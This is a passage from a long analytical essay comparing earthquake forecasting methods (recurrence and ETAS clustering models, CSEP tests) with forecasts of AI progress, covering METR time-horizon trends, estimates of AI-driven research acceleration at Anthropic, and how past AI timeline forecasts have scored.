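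Time horizons look more promising because minutes are equal units. But METR's estimated horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one version change would have added more capability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5. This happens in any exponential trend, since a period longer than one doubling time adds more than everything before it.

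Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may come from how long tasks take people. The time a person needs may rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a less able person may need a constant multiple of a more able person's time. AI systems that improved by equal steps of difficulty would then show exponential growth in minutes. The share of METR's tasks that a system completes supports this reading, because it rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. The same results therefore look like steady progress when measured by tasks completed and explosive growth when measured in minutes.

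This does not make every forecast from METR's graph wrong. If a horizon reaches one year in 2029, relabelling the axis with test scores or logarithms doesn't change that date. But a forecaster who fits a new straight line on the new scale can get a very different date, so choosing a scale amounts to choosing a curve. Relabelling also leaves open what a one-year horizon means for a company. In a footnote, Lewis points out that the threshold is the essential link between the extrapolation and what people care about, and calls postponing that question "a bit too convenient". Compute forecasts such as Cotra's have the same gap.

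Lewis's remedy is to forecast outcomes that matter in themselves, such as revenue or unemployment. A doubling of unemployment would matter even if we had no theory of AI capability. But these outcomes lag behind the technology, and employment depends on much besides AI.

### Tasks without an automatic mark

Much of the recent progress has come in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in its measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can reward every correct answer. AI research also involves decisions, such as which idea to pursue, whose quality may stay unclear for months.

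METR added tasks of this kind to its November 2026 report. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another task, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The systems are improving at this work too. METR rated the designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These are verbal ratings by a small group of experts, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

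Earlier evaluations showed the same unevenness. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's tasks were too easy to find the limit of its ability, but METR still judged that it probably couldn't automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) described the later Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. An evaluator who knew only about the gains on checkable tasks might well have expected the milestone sooner.

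The gap is also large in companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80 per cent horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that companies measured on internal work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At a four-month doubling time, a forecaster who required a one-year horizon on real work instead of on benchmark tasks would therefore add about 20 months to the forecast.

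That assumes the gap stays the same size. Naam found that it was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. The benchmark figures are estimates converted from Epoch AI's capabilities index, not measured on METR's tasks, so the exact ratios depend on that conversion.

### The replies

Kwa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in their original study. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novel situations, real-time coordination and limited resources. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks than task length would predict, but the trend over time was similar for more and less messy tasks. A constant gap like this would delay the milestone without changing the doubling time.

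This is a good reply for the range they tested. Their average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, but they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. So the result doesn't show whether the trend is the same for the kind of work METR's November tasks were aimed at.

METR found similar trends in other domains, but at different levels. On its page of measurements, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. At a four-month doubling time, horizons take 13 months to grow tenfold, so the choice of domain can matter more than Kokotajlo's choice between one year and three. The trend also doesn't hold everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time humans take on a task was a poor guide to AI success when METR tried video-understanding tasks, and that another group found the same across a broad range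 of economically relevant tasks.

Some defenders of the measure compare it with scaling laws, which have held up despite also lacking a full explanation. They add that horizons reached an hour or more around the time programmers began to leave whole tasks to AI. Lewis, by contrast, argues that AI tools transformed programming within a few months during this period, while the horizon curve continued on its trend without any visible change.

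How much METR's judgment tasks matter also depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder only has to be good enough that a company would give up its software engineers, and human researchers could still choose the experiments. A system with poor research judgment might therefore qualify, and it could speed up research by running more experiments. Poor judgment is a much bigger problem for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the central milestone in the AI Futures Project's November update. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

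### What counts as a hit

Both milestones depend on which loss a company would consider worse, but no company will dismiss all its engineers, or ban AI for a year, to find out. Observers will have to infer a company's preference from spending, hiring and staff opinions, and they may disagree for a long time about whether a milestone has been reached.

Seismologists have had trouble defining the event they forecast, even though instruments record earthquakes. At Parkfield, an earthquake of any magnitude from 5.5 to 7.5 could have qualified under at least one description of the forecast. If earthquakes there follow the usual pattern, those of magnitude 5.5 or more are about three times as common as those of magnitude 6 or more. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5.5 would raise the Poisson probability for the eight years to 1993 from 31 to about 68 per cent, although the smaller earthquakes would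 rarely have broken the required 20 kilometres of fault. In the Pacific test, lowering the threshold by half a magnitude unit made the gap model pass the number test but fail the likelihood test.

A seismologist can at least calculate how a looser threshold changes the odds. The forecast event is also defined by magnitude, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 meets a threshold of 6.0 regardless of anyone's judgment. But a time horizon of one year is only a proxy for the Automated Coder. A system could reach that horizon before any company was willing to part with its engineers, or a company might be willing long before a system reached it.

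A dispute of this kind arose in November 2026 over Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report on the company that it already had.

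METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. The twofold threshold falls inside METR's range, so measurement uncertainty alone leaves open whether it has been met. The wording is also ambiguous, since it could require AI to account for all of the doubling or only most of it. On the stricter reading, METR's central estimate falls short.

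## When one event changes the rate of the next

The argument over Anthropic's threshold is about whether AI already speeds up the research that produces the next AI. If it does, extending past growth is risky, because trend extrapolation assumes that the process behind the measurements stays the same, and human researchers did most of the work behind that growth.

A recurrence model makes a similar assumption about a fault, since it draws every interval between earthquakes from one distribution. It starts counting again from zero after each large earthquake, but earthquakes often set off others nearby.

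### Pairs of large earthquakes

Rong and colleagues quote a 2002 paper's description of the recurrence view, in which the probability that a fault breaks again immediately is zero and the hazard then rises steadily until about the average interval. Kagan and Jackson had already tested this idea in 1999 on all the pairs of shallow earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more that struck near each other between 1976 and 1998. The times between paired earthquakes clustered near zero.

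Under a strict recurrence model, such pairs should almost never occur on the same stretch of fault. If the average interval is 100 years and the spread is the one Nishenko assumed for every fault, a lognormal curve gives less than one chance in a trillion that the next earthquake comes within 20 years of the last.

The bunching is weaker evidence that earthquakes cluster, because short intervals are more common than long ones in a short catalogue even when earthquakes are unrelated. Two earthquakes at random times in a 22-year catalogue have a 9 per cent chance of falling within a year of each other, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of being 20 to 21 years apart. The peak near zero shows clustering only if it is higher than unrelated earthquakes would produce. Rong and colleagues think the 1999 study does confirm clustering. They accept that seismologists can dispute whether the second earthquake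 in a pair broke the same patch of fault, but people nearby are in danger either way.

### Adding up the past earthquakes

The standard clustering model is called ETAS, for Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence. It starts with a constant background rate, as a Poisson model does. Every past earthquake then adds a term that is large at first and fades with time. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(a(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

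where μ is the background rate, tᵢ and Mᵢ are the time and magnitude of each past earthquake, and M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the count. K, a, c and p are constants that seismologists fit to past records. The top of the fraction makes a large earthquake trigger more aftershocks than a small one. The bottom makes the effect fade roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the earthquake. Omori, whose forecast of quiet for the Pacific coast failed in 1907, had discovered this pattern of decay in the 1890s.

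Suppose a region normally has 0.02 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a day, about seven a year, and then has one of magnitude 7. With the invented but realistic values K = 0.01, a = 1, c = 0.05 days and p = 1, the magnitude 7 earthquake adds about ten earthquakes a day one day later, one a day ten days later and 0.1 a day a hundred days later. Its contribution falls to the background rate after 500 days.

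Over the first week, this adds up to about 50 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more. By the Gutenberg–Richter pattern, about one in a thousand of them should reach magnitude 7, so the chance of another earthquake at least as large within the week is about 5 per cent. In an ordinary week it is about 0.014 per cent. The large earthquake has raised the chance about 350-fold, just when a recurrence model puts it at zero. The true figure would be a little higher, because each aftershock adds its own term to the sum.

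Even so, there is a 95 per cent chance that no second magnitude 7 earthquake comes that week. Clustering models also give little warning of an earthquake that strikes after a long quiet period, because the rate is then close to its background level.

### Tests of the clustering models

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) tests forecasts under common rules, against earthquakes that happen after the forecasts are made. In 2012 Kagan and colleagues reported that its centres in California, Japan, Switzerland and New Zealand were testing hundreds of models. As far as they knew, nobody had entered a characteristic earthquake model, although anyone could have.

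ETAS is now the reference model for official short-term forecasts, so newer models have to beat it. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a benchmark for neural network forecasts, runs CSEP's tests on neural networks and on ETAS. These tests, like those of Nishenko's forecast, compare the real earthquake record with records simulated from each model. Of the three models tested, only ETAS forecast magnitudes.

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) found that ETAS underpredicted the largest bursts by a factor of 8.3 in counts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and above. Including earthquakes down to magnitude 3.0 made the shortfall look like only a factor of 2.8. An alternative model based on an exponential function overpredicted, forecasting up to 9,957 earthquakes after a magnitude 7.0 sequence.

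*Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) replayed the Chinese record month by month, giving the models only earlier data each time. Each forecast used 100,000 simulations, yet in some places more earthquakes occurred than in any of them, and not only during one exceptional event. Letting the background rate vary from place to place improved ETAS at some scales, but the results at others were ambiguous. A replay is weaker evidence than a prospective test because its designers already know what happened.

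### When AI does the research

In AI, the corresponding idea is that capable systems make the next ones arrive sooner. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* sets out the feedback as a contest between two forces. Better AI does more research, but each new improvement is harder to find. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, A is the multiplier from better algorithms and m is how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and the amount of research labour grows in proportion to A. If j is how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, then

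growth rate of A ∝ A^(j − m)

and each doubling of A takes 2^(m − j) times as long as the one before. If j is larger than m by 0.15, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time, as in the AI 2027 curve. If j is smaller than m by 0.15, each takes 11 per cent more. A small difference between two numbers that are hard to measure therefore decides whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Aftershocks have a similar threshold. If each earthquake directly triggers an average of n others, and n is below 1, one earthquake leads to an average total of 1/(1 − n) earthquakes, counting itself. For n = 0.8 the total is five. If n is 1 or more, the sequence need not end, but real sequences die out. Nobody knows which side of the threshold AI research is on, and the effect of a better algorithm does not fade as an earthquake's does.

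### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

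The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to Phoenix's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes His Mind* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is that the pace doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

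The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that benchmark overfitting, or unusually slow progress at Anthropic in the past, could have made the estimate too high.

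Measured by time horizon, however, progress slowed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. The comparison is limited because the second year ended before most of the period in which AECI rose fastest, and the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. The first year also included the move to reasoning models, which Epoch AI considers the cause of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

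Whether the data show a change in rate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data from public models alone could be explained as a single jump with the release of Mythos and no change in the rate otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, but only Anthropic's staff and the people it gives access to can see them.

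#### How much of it AI caused

METR's guess of 80 per cent for AI's share applied only to October 2026. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

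Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. Even those who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

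Cotra worked out how much AI must speed up researchers if it doubles overall progress. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. The growth rates in Alexander's review give a similar answer of 3.2 times. New algorithms also need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to

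√(labour × experiment compute)

and making it three times as fast with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimates that today's uplift to research labour is around tenfold. In informal polls some Anthropic employees put it as high as 12-fold, but METR gave those answers little weight.

This calculation can also be evidence against the 80 per cent figure. If AI makes research labour only three or four times as productive, it cannot explain most of a doubling in progress, so something else must have contributed. Kwa (2026), in a July note for METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on the company's figure of eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed with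 his conclusion.

The extra help may have come from compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles research compute, progress doubles, but compute accounts for 45 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying the remaining 55 per cent to METR's estimate of 80 per cent attributes about 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments.

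### A forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of one arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

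They started from the 1.7-fold speed-up they had calculated from METR's figures. This is close to 2^0.8, or 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. They then used several methods to find a date.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
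| Extending the extra speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the levels of automation in Anthropic's research | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

Most of these dates depend directly on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. If the company's progress was unusual, or if METR misjudged its cause, several of the dates would move together.

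The method behind the earliest date works like the conditional formula for Parkfield, which by 1985 had ruled out 36 per cent of the possible intervals. Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's August version, the probability of a speed-up that large was less than 4 per cent, so the filter removed more than 96 per cent of the runs.

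The surviving runs come from a small corner of the model's original assumptions. They may describe the world correctly, but an outcome this unlikely may also mean that the model's structure is wrong, which filtering the runs cannot fix. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, their forecast became slower, because the runs that met this requirement had slower growth than the others.

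The surprise also depends on treating 1.7 as known. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.4 after the same conversion. If the ratio of 1.4 from all developers' models is right, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for this year.

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, but he changed his mind less about how much extra labour speeds up progress. A doubling without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the view that labour is nearly useless without more compute. It is only weak evidence on whether compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which he finds more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers could not find them without larger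 training runs.

METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson expects AI to automate its own research sooner than he used to, but he is less sure than the AI Futures Project that progress would then keep accelerating.

### Deliberate slowdowns

People can also change the rate, sometimes on purpose. In Oklahoma, the oil and gas industry disposed of wastewater underground, which raised the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more from about two a year to around 900 in 2015. The number fell after regulators limited the disposal. No forecast based on the earlier record could have predicted the rise or the fall.

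In 2026 several groups proposed slowing AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Tadepalli favours limits on research compute because he thinks research compute contributed much of the acceleration.

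The AI Futures Project's date therefore depends on a condition, and it is not the same as a forecast of what will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of the milestone in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10 per cent chance if somebody does. If a slowdown has a 30 per cent chance of happening, the overall probability is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52

or 52 per cent. A reader who takes the 70 per cent as the whole forecast will be too confident, even if the forecaster is right about the technology.

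A slowdown is hard to forecast from past data because the companies have never agreed to one. It may also come too late to affect a milestone if companies misjudge how far their models have advanced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

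An AI forecast may change the outcome it predicts. Nishenko's probabilities had no effect on the faults around the Pacific, but Lifland and colleagues published their date for the milestone together with a call to prevent it. If governments or companies respond by pausing, the milestone may not arrive in 2027, and nobody will be able to tell from its absence whether the forecast was sound.

Forecasters can also use the condition to excuse a miss. If a company delayed one model by two months for safety tests, a supporter of the forecast could call that a substantial slowdown, while a critic could call it routine. Forecasters could prevent this argument by defining a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as a pause of at least six months in training new leading models at a named company, and by publishing a second date for the case in which one happens.

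## How forecasts from AI trends have scored

Nobody can score a forecast of the Automated Coder until it arrives or the forecast period ends. But AI forecasters have published predictions about benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue in 2025 and 2026, and we can now check many of these. Doing so is a rough version of the test that Rong and colleagues applied to Nishenko's probabilities.

### The AI 2027 scenario against the calendar

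The AI 2027 scenario made many dated numerical predictions, so its authors could grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, a leading company in the scenario reached a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, so the pace on this measure was roughly a third.

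In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in its scenario, AI 2027. Among the benchmarks, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, lagged furthest. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. In July the project raised its overall estimate to about 75 per cent.

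The figure depends on how the results are combined. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the category averages were the better guide.

The score also depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical fast run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A prospective test has to use the published curve, because that is the forecast that was fixed in writing.

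The August regrading by Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a score for the whole scenario should keep every prediction that has come due. They also reported misses that can't be measured as a pace. By mid-2026 the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario, and the leading American companies had weaker security than Lifland and colleagues had expected.

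The speed-up that AI gives to software research was the hardest item to measure, and its score changed the most. In August it was well behind the scenario, partly because Lifland and colleagues had lowered their estimate of where it started. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they judged it to be five months ahead.

### Dates that moved both ways

The same group has revised its dates for the larger milestones many times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists each forecaster's medians, the dates by which they gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April.

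| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030.

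Several newspapers made the 2025 revisions look larger than they were by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 a 15 per cent chance, 2029 and 2030 10 per cent each, and spreads the other 45 per cent over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50 per cent.

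It's reasonable to revise a forecast, but the direction of the next revision should be hard to guess, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now. By this standard, forecasts made before 2025 look worse than those made since. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone the same way only one time in 16. In 2021 he was discounting early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

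There is also a limit to how far a probability should swing. If p is the first probability that a forecaster gives to an event, the squares of all the later changes should add up, on average over many such forecasts, to no more than

p(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, lowers the estimate to 20 per cent and then raises it to 55. The squared changes are 0.09 and 0.12, which add up to 0.21, just within the limit of 0.25. One swing of that size is ordinary, but a forecaster who makes several is probably reacting to noise or using a model that keeps failing.

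The reasons for the revisions suggest both learning and a weak model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his date later by two years because of corrections to mistakes that had been in the timelines model from the start, and because of a trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The April 2026 shift came mostly from new measurements, including METR's version 1.1 and the results of three new AI systems, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. New data should move a forecast like this, but he also lowered his horizon requirement for the Automated Coder, which was a change of judgment.

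In August the group also began forecasting on the assumption that AI moves as fast as is technically feasible. Until then its members had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, so the August medians are not for quite the same event as the earlier ones.

Lifland had distrusted the 2025 model and chose 2030 for the superhuman coder, against the model's forecast of December 2028. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. Less than three months later the group expected a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. None of these forecasts can be scored yet, and some will be hard to prove wrong. Lifland's August range for the Automated Coder, from his 10 per cent date to his 90 per cent date, ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, so it will be much easier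 to prove wrong.

### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, forecast the longest 50 per cent time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. She wrote that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

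Seven weeks later, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she said the forecast was much too conservative. The estimate was very uncertain, but of the 19 tasks in METR's set that it thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that AI systems would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours.

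METR measured newer models on longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, Cotra's 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five, so this single outcome does not show that her forecast was badly calibrated. It is more informative that the result was higher than she expected, because she had underestimated AI progress before, as she acknowledged in the title of her March article.

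Her second guess may turn out slightly high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the trend would reach 100 hours around February 2027. The comparison is rough because the February and November measurements used different tasks.

Cotra also doubts that horizons of many weeks mean much. A team can divide a month-long project into parts, while one person usually has to fix a bug alone. If AI systems can also divide work this way, one that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might make steady progress on projects of any size. A forecast of a 2,000-hour horizon would then be hard to score.

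### Forecasters compared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

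Todd also scored his own forecasts. Most of the forecasts in the table below come from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, and the last three rows come from AI 2027 and a separate survey. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
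| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon, end of 2026 | most forecasters | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | AI 2027 authors | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | AI 2027 authors | 85% | 74.5% |
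| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | survey respondents | 88% | 81% |

Five of the seven were too slow. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth of 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also read benchmark scores on a linear scale. At a steady rate of progress, a low score that has just risen from 2 to 4 per cent will next reach about 8 per cent, not the 6 per cent that a linear scale suggests.

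Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

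Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, though his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought a 50 per cent time horizon of eight hours was plausible by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

The verdict would reverse if the forecast were judged against companies' internal work. In Naam's comparison, the 80 per cent horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. The scenario's horizons were forecasts of METR's measure, so this isn't strictly a miss. But a reader who took them as forecasts of what AI would do inside a company would have been much too early.

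### The plain trend as a null model

The null model for AI capability is that the trend continues at the same rate. It has done better than most panels, though like them it has usually been too slow. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will write their own software with AI, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a line to METR's horizons for leading models released before February 2025. All eight later models were above the line, and half had horizons at least 3.6 times as long as it predicted. At a doubling time of seven months, a factor of 3.6 puts a model about 13 months ahead of the trend.

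Nishenko's error was about the same size in the other direction. He expected about 17.5 zones to have the forecast earthquake, and five did. Both errors came partly from the choice of historical data. Nishenko's list favoured unusually active zones, and the AI trend line averaged recent progress with five slower years.

Fitting the trend to a shorter history would have helped. The table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025 and extends it ten months, to the release of GPT-6 Astra, using three doubling times that were available to forecasters by the end of January 2026.

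| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 13 hours |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 23 hours |
| METR's version 1.1 | 3.6 months | 33 hours |
| Measured | – | about 40 hours |

The starting value has a wide error bar, so the hours are unreliable, but the rows would be in the same order from any starting value. In a second comparison, Malo and colleagues got a working week in December 2026 by extending the trend since 2023, and in November 2027 by extending the trend since 2019. METR's November report favours the trend since 2023.

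The shortest doubling time would have forecast badly, however. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 70 days for SWE-bench Verified, which they distrusted. Extending o3's 110 minutes at that rate for ten months gives about 34 hours in February 2026, almost three times what METR measured for Opus 4.6. Trends fitted to short periods have also done well while growth was speeding up. If growth slows, as *METR Time Horizons* forecast it would by 2027, the recent rate will give forecasts that are too high, and the long average may do better.

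### A null model for things that have never happened

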